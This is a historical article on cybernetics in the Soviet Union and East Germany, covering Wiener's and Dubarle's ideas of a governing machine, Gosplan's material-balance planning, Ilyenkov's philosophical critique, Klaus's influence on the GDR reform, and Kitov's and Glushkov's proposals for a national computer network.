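# Soviet cybernetics and Eastern bloc fiction on benevolent machine government

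## Cybernetics, the planned economy and the idea of a governing machine

From the 1950s to the 1980s, scientists, officials and novelists in the Soviet Union and its allied states argued over whether computers should steer a society for its own good. The state owned almost all Soviet industry, and Gosplan, the State Planning Committee, drew up a national plan that set what each branch would make and what supplies it would get. Some mathematicians and engineers thought computers could do this work better. Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician in Kyiv, wanted a nationwide automated system, OGAS, to gather economic data and manage the economy. Ministers, reform economists and philosophers opposed such schemes for different reasons. Over the same decades the Polish writer Stanisław Lem and the Russian brothers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky wrote fiction about people in the care of something wiser than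 themselves. Soviet engineers built very little of what the planners proposed, and the novels are thought experiments, so nobody could point to a working case on most of the disputed questions.

Planners and novelists took their vocabulary from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded the subject in 1948 with his book *Cybernetics* and derived its name from the Greek word for steersman.

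### Feedback, homeostasis and the black box

A thermostat illustrates the main terms. Someone sets a temperature. When the room falls below it, the device opens the damper or sends more fuel to the furnace, and when the room grows too warm, it cuts the supply. Feedback means using information about the result of an action to correct the next action. Wiener called this kind negative because the correction opposes what the system is already doing.

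The house then stays close to the chosen temperature whatever the weather. Physiologists call the same kind of regulation in a living body homeostasis. Wiener noted that in the higher animals a change of half a degree in body temperature is generally a sign of illness, and a lasting change of five degrees is scarcely compatible with life. Lem later used the word "homeostat" for a machine that would keep a whole society within limits in this way.

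Most householders have never opened their thermostat's case. They know the dial and the warmth, so the device is a black box to them, something known only by its inputs and outputs. Wiener defined the term in the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1961). A person chose the temperature setting, and nothing in the mechanism determines what it ought to be.

Feedback can also make a system unstable. Suppose the heating system multiplies any instruction by a factor *A*, and the thermostat subtracts a fraction *λ* of the output from the original instruction *X*. The output is then *X* × *A*/(1 + *λA*). If *λA* is large, the output is roughly *X*/*λ* and hardly depends on *A*, so a good controller can hold a system steady without knowing much about it. But if the response comes late, *λA* can reach −1 at some frequency of oscillation, the denominator falls to zero, and the system swings out of control.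 For a pure delay, Wiener calculated that feedback stays stable only while *λ* is below one. With *λ* at 1.2, a room two degrees too cold becomes 2.4 degrees too warm after one correction and nearly 2.9 too cold after the next. A planning office that uses last year's reports to correct this year's output also works with a delay, and nobody has measured how the economy responds.

### Why Wiener distrusted the social uses

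In 1948 Wiener claimed that one theory covered the control of machines and of animals. He saw the fast computer as an ideal central nervous system for automatic equipment, with thermometers and photocells as senses and motors as limbs, and he expected factories without workers to follow. He also granted that communication holds a society together and that feedback matters in it. The anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead urged him to concentrate on this, but he refused. Soviet enthusiasts later took up the programme he had declined.

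Wiener concluded that the social sciences could never deliver more than a few reliable decimal places. One reason was that social statistics come in short runs under changing conditions. Figures for the steel industry from before and after the Bessemer process, he argued, do not belong in one series, since they describe two different industries. Another reason was that investigators disturb what they study, so a study of the stock market is likely to upset the market.

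Wiener also worried about who would hold the controls. He thought the free market had "no homeostasis whatever", only booms, failures and broken coalitions, a criticism that advocates of central planning might have welcomed. But he was just as critical of friends who hoped to engineer stability from above. He compared them to the mice who agree that someone should bell the cat, and asked who would stop ruthless people from taking over the new instruments. He thought control of communications did more than anything else to destabilize a large society. Some of his colleagues hoped that the benefits of understanding society better would outweigh the contribution of cybernetics to the concentration of power. Writing in 1947, Wiener called this "a very slight hope".

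### Dubarle's governing machine

The phrase "governing machine" came from a review of Wiener's *Cybernetics*, which was published in Paris and the United States on 22 October 1948. The review, by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar trained in mathematical logic, appeared in *Le Monde* on 28 December under the heading "Towards the governing machine". Dubarle had returned to an older meaning of the word cybernetics, apparently without intending to. The philosopher Mathieu Triclot points out in *La machine à gouverner* (2010) that the physicist André-Marie Ampère had used the word in 1834 for the science of government, and that Wiener did not know this.

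Dubarle began with machines that engineers had built or could foresee, such as anti-aircraft predictors, automatic clerks for the postal bank and chess players. He then asked whether a machine might collect information on production and the market, combine it with the average psychology of human beings, and work out how a situation would probably develop. The French text, reprinted by the activist group Pièces et main d'œuvre in *Règne machinal* (2021), gives economic phenomena as the first example of what such a machine could handle. Wiener's English version omits economic phenomena and mentions only movements of opinion.

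According to the argument, human affairs allow only probable predictions, but the anti-aircraft predictor also works with probabilities, so prediction is possible in principle. The chess machine shows that a machine can pick a favourable decision, at least within limits. Government resembles a game in the mathematician John von Neumann's sense, with players, moves and incomplete rules. A state with the machine would be the best-informed player in every game at once. Everyone else would have to choose between near-immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan, and the state would not need to use violence.

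Dubarle doubted that a governing machine was near. Besides the volume of data it would need, he saw that people change the rules as they react to each result, and he cited the opinion polls that had just wrongly predicted the American presidential election. He thought the predictions could become stable in only two ways. Either the mass of players remains ignorant while skilled players exploit it, or the mass agrees to leave its decisions to a few privileged leaders. He thought this would eventually lead to a world state that used deliberate injustice to secure the statistical happiness of the masses, "a world worse than hell for every clear ...". He soon moderated this prophecy. According to Triclot, he wrote in the journal *Esprit* in September 1950 that the means for a scientifically effective government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it.

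Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, quoted the review at length but saw a different danger. He feared that a person or group would use the machine to control everyone else, and that leaders would manage populations by techniques as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them. He did not fear the machine itself, which in the revised edition of 1954 he called "far too crude and imperfect" to control humanity on its own. He also warned about delegating decisions to machines. A machine that cannot learn will carry out its instructions literally, like the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story, which grants a father's wish for money through his son's death, while one that can learn will not necessarily decide as its owners would have. Wiener extended these warnings to "machines of flesh and blood", meaning bureaus, armies and corporations.

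### How Gosplan made a plan

Gosplan was a governing machine of this kind that did its calculations on paper. According to the study *Soviet Strategy for Economic Growth*, its staff in the late 1920s set the main targets for electricity, steel and machine tools "intuitively", from rough estimates of resources, and worked out the rest of the economy from there. This grew into the method of material balances. For each major good, planners drew up a table with sources of supply (production, imports, stocks) on one side and uses on the other, and corrected the figures by hand until the two sides roughly agreed.

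An invented example for steel shows how a round of corrections went. Suppose the mills can make 96 million tonnes, imports bring 1 million and stocks can spare 3 million, for a total supply of 100 million. Machine building asks for 45 million, construction for 35 million, pipe and rail for 15 million, and all other users for 10 million, or 105 million in all. The planners could close the gap of 5 million tonnes by importing more, running down stocks further, telling users to manage with less, or ordering more from the mills.

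Suppose planners order 5 million more tonnes of steel to cover a shortage. Making that steel takes coking coal, ore and machinery, and producing those takes more steel. If each extra tonne uses up a fifth of a tonne along the way, the 5 million tonnes require another 1 million, which require another 200,000, and so on, for a total of 5/(1 − 0.2), or 6.25 million tonnes. A planner who stops after the first correction leaves a shortage of 1 million tonnes in a table that appears to balance. The tables for coal, ore and machinery no longer balance either, even if they did before.

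Merchants and Mechanics' blog post *An Economic History of Russia* (2017) quotes a fuller example from the economist Alec Nove. Expanding Siberian oil production requires large-diameter pipe, road-making machines, perhaps a railway line, and houses for the workers. Pipe and rails need steel, and steel needs ore and coking coal. These may need new investment, which in turn needs machines made of steel, so no planner could trace all the effects of one change.

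The planning problem can be written in algebra. Let *y* be the list of goods wanted for final use, *x* the list of total outputs, and *M* a table of how much of each good goes into a unit of every other. Then *x* = *Mx* + *y*, and the solution is the series *x* = *y* + *My* + *M*²*y* + …, in which each further term is another round of corrections. *M* has an entry for every pair of goods, so a hundred goods give 10,000 entries and a thousand give a million. Most may be zero, but planners still have to establish which. A fully detailed central plan would have covered at least hundreds of thousands of items. The planners therefore grouped goods together, but then supply and demand for "steel" could match in tonnes even when the one width of pipe that an oilfield needed did not exist.

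When time was short, planners had reason to cut a user's allotment instead of raising output, because a cut left the coal and ore tables unchanged, provided that the user really could manage with less. As the economist Susan Linz explains in *Material Balances*, when a good ran short, planners kept its price the same and rationed it by priority, typically leaving consumer sectors without. Managers knew their targets would be high, so they learned to protect themselves by asking for more supplies than they needed and reporting less capacity than they had. With computers, planners could hope to carry the series above as far as they liked, but computers could not by themselves correct false entries in the table.

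### From pseudoscience to routine

When computers arrived, Soviet philosophers had only just stopped denouncing cybernetics, the science behind them. *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (Peters, 2012) builds on the work of Slava Gerovitch, who divided the field's Soviet history into rejection under Stalin, enthusiasm under Khrushchev, and service to the existing order under Brezhnev.

Between 1950 and 1954 the Soviet press attacked cybernetics as an American pseudoscience, and research libraries took Wiener's book out of regular circulation. Stalin died in March 1953, and public defence of the subject began in earnest in 1955. In 1956, at the congress where he denounced Stalin's crimes, Khrushchev called for the automation of whole factories. By June 1960 Wiener was a welcome guest. Peters attributes the appeal of cybernetics partly to politics, since scientists weary of ideological interference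 liked a neutral mathematical language and officials could hope to keep their control over information without Stalin's violence.

Enthusiasm for cybernetics peaked around October 1961. The Academy of Sciences' council on cybernetics published a volume called *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism* in time for the Twenty-Second Party Congress, and the Party Programme adopted by the congress gave cybernetics a leading part in building communism. Newspapers called computers "machines of communism". Practice lagged far behind, as Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009) recounts. The institute that was to design a computerised system of national economic management opened in Moscow in 1963 without a building of its own. It received its first computer, which was slow and unreliable, in 1967 and installed it in a local school. Meanwhile, the CIA had warned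 Washington that a cybernetic Soviet economy might overtake the West, apparently because its analysts mistook the enthusiasts' articles for government policy.

Between the late 1960s and the early 1970s, cybernetics stopped being a force for reform and became part of the ordinary language of Soviet administration. Computers spread during the 1970s mainly as ASUs, automated management systems that each served a single enterprise or ministry, but the national network was not built.

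### Why fiction could discuss government

The Communist Party claimed the right to decide what people need, so hardly any Soviet editor could print an essay arguing that planners should not have that right. A novelist could raise the question by setting a story on another planet or several centuries in the future. Russian writers had used this kind of indirection, which they called Aesopian language, since tsarist times. Publishers also treated much science fiction as reading for the young and good publicity for technology, and the society of the future became an approved subject once the 1961 Party Programme promised that communism would largely exist by 1980. This protection was limited. When the Strugatskys modelled the villain of *Hard to Be a God* (1964) on Stalin's police chief Beria, they first called him Rebia, and a fellow writer persuaded them to change the name to the less obvious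 Reba. Their novel *The Ugly Swans* did not come out in the Soviet Union until 1987. Indirection also makes the fiction harder to use as evidence of what its authors thought about Soviet planning, because a story about a planet of robots may be a criticism of the Soviet Union, the United States or neither, and the author had good reason not to say which.

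## The case against treating society as a control system

Under Stalin, Soviet journalists and philosophers denounced cybernetics as a capitalist fraud. In the 1960s, after the Communist Party had adopted it, committed Marxists who had seen the enthusiasm firsthand raised better objections. The East German party leadership built an economic reform around cybernetics, then turned against it.

### The press campaign of 1950–54

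The Soviet campaign against cybernetics began with mockery. In 1950 the journalist Boris Agapov wrote about the Mark III calculator, which *Time* magazine had shown on its cover in military uniform. According to Peters, Agapov introduced Wiener as a nobody, old and fleshy, with a taste for cigars, and told readers that the uniform showed whom American machines and science worked for. In April 1952 *Literaturnaya gazeta*, a leading literary paper, ran an article titled "Cybernetics – a 'Science' of Obscurantists". Others followed, including "The Science of Modern Slaveholders".

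In 1953 an author writing as "Materialist" in *Voprosy filosofii* (Questions of Philosophy) made the philosophical case. He complained that cyberneticians extended the principles of computing machines to nature and society "without due regard for their qualitative peculiarities". In 1954 the *Concise Dictionary of Philosophy* added the political charge that cybernetics aimed to turn workers into an extension of the machine and to replace "living, thinking man, fighting for his interests" in industry and war. According to *Baltic Worlds*, critics also alleged that capitalists wanted to replace strikers with obedient machines, and soldiers with consciences with "indifferent metallic monsters".

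Without the abuse, the argument has some substance. A theory that describes a worker and a machine tool in the same terms, as things that receive signals and correct their output, leaves out that the worker can refuse. Strikes and mutinies happen because the people who carry out orders can also judge them. An owner or a general with automatic equipment no longer has to reckon with that judgement, so a theory that ignores it suits whoever gives the orders. Wiener, the target of the insults, agreed with much of this. He warned that automation was "bound to devalue the human brain" and that a person of average ability would have nothing left to sell.

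The critics contradicted themselves by calling cybernetics both a pseudoscience and a tool for building automated weapons, since a pseudoscience would be no use for building weapons. They could have avoided the contradiction by separating the engineering from the social theory, because an automatic gun can hit its target even if the comparison between a society and a machine is nonsense. Soviet practice came close to making this separation. Secret military libraries apparently kept their copies of Wiener's book, and scientists could work on cybernetic problems as long as they avoided the word "cybernetics". *The Introduction of Cybernetics in the GDR* (Segal, 2021) describes a similar case, in which the 1953 Russian translation of the American engineer Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, the founding work of information theory, avoided the words "information", "entropy"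 and "mathematical".

The critics also accused only foreigners of dehumanising workers, although Stalin's industrial managers had borrowed the American engineer Frederick Taylor's methods for getting more out of labour.

Historians doubt that the content of cybernetics had much to do with the campaign. Peters thinks the motive was overwhelmingly anti-American and notes that Soviet critics attacked classical genetics, relativity and the chemist Linus Pauling's resonance theory in the same period. He knows of no direct evidence that Stalin took part, and Stalin seems to have known little or nothing about the subject. The information theorist Ilia Novik recalled that the philosophers berated cybernetics with "indifference and even fatigue". Segal noted that *Pravda*, the party's main newspaper, carried no article on it.

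Segal does, however, find reasons why a Marxist might have sincerely objected to cybernetics. Wiener had written that information was neither matter nor energy, and that no materialism which ignored this could survive. Cyberneticians also assumed that a system's surroundings behaved unpredictably, while Soviet Marxists held to determinism. In 1952, *Scientific American* published a diagram that presented Keynes's theory of the economy as a set of feedback loops. A reader could take it as a defence of capitalism, since an economy that corrects itself needs no planner. Critics abused unrelated sciences in the same terms, which supports Peters's account of their motives. But the worry about self-regulation was real, and it returned in East Germany in the 1960s, after the party had made self-regulation its policy.

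### Ilyenkov on idols

Within a few years of the rehabilitation of cybernetics in 1955, its advocates were proposing to automate the management of the whole economy. The philosopher Evald Ilyenkov (1924–1979), a Marxist with a lifelong attachment to Hegel, observed them as a member of the Academy of Sciences' council on cybernetics. According to Filosofia's *Ilyenkov, Evald*, he fought as an artillery lieutenant in the battle for Berlin, and a photograph from that time shows him visiting Hegel's grave. *Gilbert Simondon and Evald Ilyenkov on Humanism and Technocracy* (Timashov, 2023) quotes a 1965 article in which Ilyenkov and two fellow council members criticised the "hot heads" among the admirers of cybernetics, in the Soviet Union as well as the West, but said they did not want to limit the development of computing.

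Ilyenkov's main statement is the book *Idols and Ideals* (1968). Its opening, also available in Spanish as *De ídolos e ideales*, deals with religion. Ilyenkov argued that people made God in their own image and then forgot they had done so. He thought an ideal should show people what they could become, but the icon of the suffering Christ showed medieval believers what they already were, exhausted and submissive, and put a gold frame around it. The frame discouraged them from asking whether they should live that way at all, and an ideal that does this has become an idol.

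Ilyenkov thought that some cyberneticians were making an idol of the machine. They started from the true claim that a person resembles a machine in certain respects, then dropped the qualification and declared that a person was only a machine. That made it easy to treat what he called the Big Machine, the sum of all existing and possible machines, as the goal of history, and living individuals as its more or less suitable tools. Ilyenkov thought machines should serve people, who should hand all purely mechanical work to them and spend the time they gain on science, art, creative production and the running of society.

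An engineer studying an office might model a clerk as a device that takes in forms and gives out decisions. The model fits well because the office has already reduced the clerk's job to that. If the engineer mistakes the model for what a clerk is, he will design the next office around it, and it will fit even better. The same can happen to a whole society under automatic control. A designer who bases his settings on how people now behave has turned a description into a goal without ever deciding that it should be one. Ilyenkov expected the existing order to benefit. In his view, mythologised cybernetics reconciled people to inhuman work by making it seem scientifically justified.

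Ilyenkov used the word "machine" broadly enough to include the market and the state bureaucracy. In the book he explicitly criticises Western technocrats, but Timashov thinks he was also criticising the socialist countries, where the bureaucratic apparatus was still in place. In a 1966 paper Ilyenkov had called state ownership necessary but only a first step. Dynkina (2024), in *The Technocratic Project of the Future and Its Criticism by E. V. Ilyenkov*, quotes a blunter remark about Alexander Bogdanov, the Bolshevik philosopher whose novel *Red Star* depicts a planned society on Mars. Ilyenkov meant it as a criticism when he called Bogdanov's novels a utopia "realised by us and in our country".

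The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, with whom Timashov compares Ilyenkov, would have objected to Ilyenkov's remedy. Like Ilyenkov, Simondon attacked the worship of machines and the technocrats' wish for unconditional power. But he refused to treat machines as mere means, because a person who commands a population of mechanical slaves in order to master the world is still thinking in terms of mastery. He also thought that even workers who owned their machines would remain cut off from them if they did not understand them. Ilyenkov would have accepted the point about ownership, but he would not have given up his belief that people should set the ends and machines should serve them.

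In *Humanism and Science*, Ilyenkov argued that a person who always follows the most rigorous calculation, even against conscience, will eventually wrong somebody. Circumstances are endless and interconnected, so no calculation can include them all, and sooner or later the harm lies in something left out as inessential. This objection applies directly to planning. Ilyenkov also rejected following conscience while ignoring the facts, which leaves a person like Don Quixote, noble and beaten, and often useful to scoundrels. He thought that the only full solution was communism, a society whose circumstances would no longer force a choice between reason and conscience. He called the worship of science for its own sake a new Moloch, and he described the worship of the "cybernetic-mathematical notion" as "the newest deity on the altar", in a line that Andy Blunden (2019) quoted in a mailing-list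 discussion.

### The thinking ear

Ilyenkov had first put his objections into a satirical tale, "The Mystery of the Black Box", written in 1962. The literary monthly *Novy Mir* turned it down. He published it elsewhere and later reprinted it in *Idols and Ideals*. *The philosophical disability of reason*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, summarizes the plot. A cybernetician named Adam Adamich decides that the brain is essentially the same as a computer, except that it improves more slowly, and he builds machines that teach and improve themselves. One of them, a thinking ear, learns to hear everything on Earth. There are no sounds in space, so it has nothing left to hear, yet its program still requires it to improve. The machines solve the problem by setting up a Black Box, a higher machine into which contradictions and unwanted data disappear. In the end they blame Adam Adamich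 for thinking too much, cut off his head and replace it with a memory device.

The ear is the best thing in Ilyenkov's story. Its maker gave it a standard for improvement but no purpose for the improvement to serve, so its instructions include no stopping point. Ilyenkov invented the consequences, and his satire is not evidence that real machines would behave this way.

### The cyberneticians' reply

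Andrei Kolmogorov, the leading Soviet probability theorist, had given the cyberneticians' answer in his 1961 lecture "Automata and Life". He held that a materialist had no sound objection in principle to an artificial being that lives and thinks, and that people would lose nothing of value by understanding how their own minds work. Ilyenkov was also a materialist, so he had to explain what a machine would lack.

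Veniamin Pushkin and Arkady Ursul later gave a fuller defence in Marxist terms in *Informatics, Cybernetics, Intellect* (1979). The *Radical Philosophy* essay pairs their arguments with answers from Ilyenkov's writings, most of which predate the book. Pushkin and Ursul argued that dialectics is the study of development, and that self-regulating systems such as the circulation of the blood develop by themselves, so a cybernetic account of them is already dialectical. Ilyenkov held that dialectical development comes from a relation to something outside the system, which a self-contained loop lacks. Pushkin and Ursul also argued that if social conditions shape consciousness, as Marx taught, then a social system can model and regulate it. Ilyenkov agreed that consciousness has a social origin but drew the opposite conclusion. In his view, thinking goes on between people, in their work and speech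 and the things they have made, and the brain is only its organ. He argued that building a thinking machine would require building a whole independent civilisation of machines for it to think in.

Pushkin and Ursul's remaining argument was that formal calculation counts as thought. Reasoning that begins as insight ends up as a procedure, they said, so anyone who denies that a procedure is thought denies the results of past thinking. Ilyenkov replied that a procedure keeps the result of thinking but not the activity, and that nobody can recover the insight by running the procedure backwards.

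Ilyenkov supported the social account of mind with the school for deaf and blind children at Zagorsk, near Moscow. One of its pupils, Alexander Suvorov, later earned a doctorate in psychology. When a student asked him how his mind could have developed without sight or hearing, Suvorov answered that he and his fellow pupils saw and heard through the eyes of their friends and of all humankind. The case is good evidence that a mind can grow through shared activity when most of the senses are missing, but weaker evidence that a machine could never join in. If teachers can bring a child into human culture by touch alone, Ilyenkov needed a further reason why no one could bring a machine into it by some other channel, and the demand for a separate machine civilisation does not supply one.

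Kolmogorov therefore has the stronger argument about what machines can do, but his reply does not affect the argument about ends. Even if a machine could think as well as any person, its designers could still treat the people around it as its tools.

Ilyenkov also had a personal stake in the quarrel. Scientists and engineers were moving into senior posts in Soviet philosophy, and in 1974 Boris Ukraintsev, an engineer and former party official, became director of the institute where Ilyenkov worked. Ilyenkov took his revenge in 1978 with another satire, whose hero invents a science combining dog-breeding with cinema because the Russian words sound alike. The hero's intended collaborators have distorted versions of the names of well-known academicians, including Glushkov.

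### Klaus and the East German experiment

The East German party press translated the *Literaturnaya gazeta* article within about a month of publication. Georg Klaus (1912–1974), a railwayman's son from Nuremberg, changed the party's mind. The Nazis arrested him as a Communist organiser while he was studying mathematics and later sent him to Dachau, where he played blindfold chess to keep his mind in order. After the war he became professor of logic at the Humboldt University in Berlin. Unusually for someone in his position, he had never been to the Soviet Union and did not know Russian.

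Klaus approached the party with care. In a 1958 article for *Einheit*, the theoretical journal of the ruling Socialist Unity Party, he wrote seven pages about Marx and the Soviet Union before using the word "cybernetics". He cited computer speeds that would please his readers: 250 multiplications a second for the American ENIAC, 3,000 for a machine in Stockholm and 8,000 for the BESM in Moscow. The party's publishing house released his book *Cybernetics from a Philosophical Perspective* in 1961, and his collaborator Rainer Thiel recalls a feeling that the party leader, Walter Ulbricht, supported the effort.

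In the book Klaus matched the terms of cybernetics with those of dialectical materialism, the official philosophy. The control loop corresponded to the unity of opposites, and feedback to the way an effect acts back on its cause. He answered the old complaint about indeterminism by arguing that control loops keep a system stable despite unpredictable disturbances. He even suggested that game theory could simulate the class struggle. If this was right, Western cyberneticians had been developing Marxism without knowing it. He also described the party itself as a learning system. This was risky, because a learning system must be able to discover that it was wrong, and the party justified its leading role by claiming to know the laws of history already.

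Ulbricht told the party congress of January 1963 that cybernetics was "to be particularly promoted". The New Economic System, a reform that the Politburo candidates Günter Mittag and Erich Apel had worked out, began the same year. Planners replaced the Seven-Year Plan with a longer perspective plan and set industrial prices from production costs and planned profit rates. By 1964 Ulbricht was describing the aim as "self-regulation". The theorist Heinz Liebscher, a pupil of Klaus, wrote in a pamphlet with a print run of 20,000 that on the way to communism society would move from controlling (giving orders) to regulating (correcting by feedback).

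In 1965 Klaus and Gerda Schnauß applied Shannon's sampling theorem to management. The theorem states that if a signal contains no frequency higher than *B* cycles per unit of time, an observer can reconstruct it completely from samples taken at intervals shorter than 1/(2*B*). Klaus and Schnauß argued that the head of a state industrial association should find out how quickly the quantities under his care vary and use that to decide how often to check them. If the fastest cycle in a factory's output takes a month, he needs to check slightly more often than once a fortnight. With fewer checks he would miss trouble, and with more he would create "superfluous administrative work".

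The advice is sensible as a rule of thumb, but it does not apply as a theorem. Nothing limits how suddenly a factory's output can change, and the samples are reports from managers who know they are being checked and may improve their figures before an inspection.

In April 1967 Ulbricht promised the party congress that the party would work at cybernetics until it had mastered it completely. *Kybernetik und wissenschaftliche Leitungstätigkeit* (1968), an article in the functionaries' journal *Neuer Weg*, assured readers that thinking in models had been a tool of Marxism since Marx. Very little cybernetics reached the factories. According to Segal, managers were never able to apply the theories, the ministries did not act on the proposals of the commission for teaching cybernetics, and hundreds of young people who had studied the subject on exchanges with the Soviet Union came home with no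 prospect of using it. Thiel later called Ulbricht's secret working group on cybernetic strategy a farce. More modest methods fared better. Vahrenkamp (2019) describes a boom in the mathematical optimisation of freight transport, and operations research, the field it belonged to, won university chairs, which cybernetics did not.

### The party changes its mind

The reversal followed the Prague Spring. After Warsaw Pact troops ended the Czechoslovak reforms in August 1968, the party looked for similar reformers at home. Dogmatic philosophers attacked Klaus's new book on game theory for citing class enemies such as John von Neumann. Speakers at a Central Committee meeting in April 1969 condemned an essay by Liebscher, and the editor who had printed it lost his post at once. On 30 April Kurt Hager, the party's chief ideologist, denounced Liebscher by name in the party newspaper. Erich Honecker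 replaced Ulbricht in 1971 and told that year's congress that cybernetics and systems research had finally been proven to be pseudosciences.

Segal thinks the main reason for the reversal was probably fear for the party's leading role. A society that corrects itself through feedback from below has less need for a party to direct it, and Klaus's idea of a learning party came uncomfortably close to implying this. Others in East Germany voiced the concern openly. After the invasion, Gert Egler, speaking at a ceremony of the state academy of law, demanded that colleagues hunt down revisionism hidden behind cybernetic jargon. The economic reform was also in retreat, and cybernetics got some of the blame, unfairly in Segal's view. Segal acknowledges that his evidence is weakened because nearly everyone he interviewed after 1989 claimed to have been a victim of the reversal. The ban was also not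 total. Klaus went on publishing, now in a series on the critique of bourgeois ideology, and economists held a conference on cybernetics as late as 1985.

While cybernetics was in favour, its critics had trouble getting into print too. The philosophy journal did not publish Klaus Fuchs-Kittowski's review, which accused Georg Klaus of being dogmatic himself. So East German readers never saw an open argument over whether the theory was true. The party promoted cybernetics by decree and later abolished it by decree, calling it a "pseudoscience" as the Soviet press had in 1952.

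In both Hager's objection and the Stalinist one, officials were defending Marxism-Leninism against a rival account of how society works. Ilyenkov defended Marxism too, and he repeated the old complaint that the cyberneticians lost sight of what separates a person from a machine, but he made it much harder to answer. He granted that the machines worked and that the comparison was partly true, so a successful computer did not refute him as it refuted people who had called the science a sham. He also counted the state apparatus among the machines that people had come to serve. On that view, the clerks at Gosplan were machine parts before anyone gave them a computer. Ilyenkov never explained how they should balance the steel table in the meantime.

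## Kitov, Glushkov and the case for a national computer network

The first version of the cyberneticians' proposal for the clerks at Gosplan came from an army officer, Anatoly Kitov (1920–2005). Kitov fought in the Second World War and then graduated from the artillery academy in Moscow with a gold medal. The army sent him to a secret computer design bureau, where he found Wiener's *Cybernetics* in a closed library. Malinovsky (2010), in *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*, recounts that Kitov discussed the book with the mathematician Alexei Lyapunov and concluded that the official verdict on it was wrong.

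### The rehabilitation

Kitov drafted an article defending cybernetics, and Lyapunov and Sergei Sobolev, another leading mathematician, joined him as authors. They spent about three years presenting it at seminars. According to an account in *Anatoly Ivanovich Kitov*, a collection co-edited by Kitov's son Vladimir (Shilov and Kitov, 2021), the party's ideological department would not let the article appear until they had defended cybernetics in public, so Kitov and Lyapunov lectured to full halls in Moscow and Leningrad.

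"The Main Features of Cybernetics" came out in August 1955 in *Voprosy filosofii*, which had printed the attack by "Materialist" two years before. The paper divided the subject into the statistical theory of messages, the theory of fast computers and the theory of automatic control by feedback. It suggested that computers could take over many kinds of mental work, including work in the economy. At the end it limited the old charge to capitalists, accusing Western journalists of exaggerating what robots could do in order to make workers feel inferior, and declaring that under socialism automation made labour easier.

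Aksel Berg, an engineer and admiral, became the patron of cybernetics and chaired the Academy of Sciences' council on it. According to Baltic Worlds, scholars whose fields had suffered under Stalin went back to work there under new names for those fields, with geneticists doing "biological cybernetics" and mathematical economists "economic cybernetics". The economists needed the protection, because they had to fight for two years, through twelve postponements, to hold their first national conference on mathematics and computers in planning in April 1960.

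Berg also edited the council's 1961 volume, *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*. Kitov wrote the chapter on the economy and asked for a "single automated system of control" based on a network of computer centres. In its Programme of that October, the party promised computers for planning, accounting, statistics and management, so anyone proposing such a network could now quote the Programme in support.

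### Kitov's dual-purpose network

By then Kitov had been urging the idea on the leadership for almost three years. In January 1959 he wrote to Khrushchev about the need to develop computing. A commission under Berg drafted a resolution on making more computers and using them in the economy, and the Central Committee approved it.

That autumn Kitov sent a much bolder report. He worked at the Ministry of Defence's first computer centre, which he had founded, and he knew that the army had powerful machines and trained staff whose capacity it did not fully need in peacetime. He proposed that the ministry build a network of computer centres that would process economic data in peacetime and switch to military work in wartime. Civilian planners would get reliable computers without waiting for industry to build a second set, and the army would keep control of the equipment.

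Gerovitch explains in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* that the generals did not want civilian work on military installations. They had some reason for this, since outsiders would have had to connect to secret facilities, and the economy would have lost its computers at the start of a war, when planners would have had to redirect whole industries at once. But Kitov had also filled his report with sharp criticism of the ministry for neglecting computers. The commission that reviewed it condemned him, and he lost his party membership and his post.

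Kitov kept arguing for a civilian version and presented it at a Moscow conference in November 1959. State computer centres would first do calculations for enterprises that had no machines of their own, and would later join into one network for statistics, planning, supply, banking and transport. Berg and Lyapunov added their names to the paper. In September 1960 the three wrote in *Kommunist*, the party's main theoretical journal, that such a network would cut the time needed to plan supplies from three or four months to three days, halve the administrative staff and reduce the cost of the supply system to a fifth. They could not have tested these predictions, because the network did not exist. Kitov also assumed that a modest first investment would be enough and that savings would pay for the rest. A contributor to Shilov and Kitov calls this a mistake, and Glushkov later made a similar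 assumption.

### Glushkov's design

Viktor Glushkov (1923–1982) was known for his work in algebra before he took over a Kyiv computer laboratory in 1956. The laboratory became the Institute of Cybernetics in 1962. His staff had controlled steelmaking at a distant plant for several days in a row, and in the early 1960s they processed data sent from a research ship in the Atlantic. So he already knew that people could send data to a computer and use the results without travelling to it.

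In November 1962 the president of the Academy of Sciences, Mstislav Keldysh, took Glushkov to see Alexei Kosygin, then first deputy prime minister. Kosygin asked Glushkov to work out a computerised control system for the economy and put him in charge of a commission. In the memoir that Malinovsky prints, Glushkov recalled that he could visit any minister, sit in a corner and watch the minister make decisions. He spent a week studying the Central Statistical Administration, and in 1963 he went to at least a hundred factories, mines and farms.

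The economist Vasily Nemchinov already had a simpler scheme. He wanted large state computer centres in a few cities, to which officials would bring their problems and from which they would carry away the answers. Glushkov thought this out of date. He designed a network with three levels:

- One main centre in Moscow would serve the government. It would look for good variants of the plan and warn of imbalances between branches.
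- Between 100 and 200 regional centres in the large industrial cities would exchange data over fast lines. An operator could copy a magnetic tape in Vladivostok directly on to a tape in Moscow.
- About 20,000 local points in ministries, large enterprises and district offices would collect the data and do the first processing.

Under the existing rules, a hypothetical pipe mill that finished 400 tonnes in a day would have reported this separately to the planning, supply, statistical and financial authorities. In Glushkov's system, a clerk would have entered the figure once, at the local point, and it would have gone into a common data bank. Officials from all four authorities could then have read the same record from any point in the network, after the system automatically checked their identity.

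The 1964 draft of the network prohibited economic information from circulating outside the system. Glushkov's team hoped this would stop officials from altering figures as they passed them up the hierarchy. A manager would no longer be able to give the planners one number and the bank another, though he could still enter a false one at the start.

Besides the network, Glushkov developed mathematical models for managing the economy. The 1964 models are harder to judge, because nobody can now check what they would have calculated. Glushkov recalled that the government commission removed the whole economic part of the proposal and burned it as top secret, and that his institute could not keep a copy.

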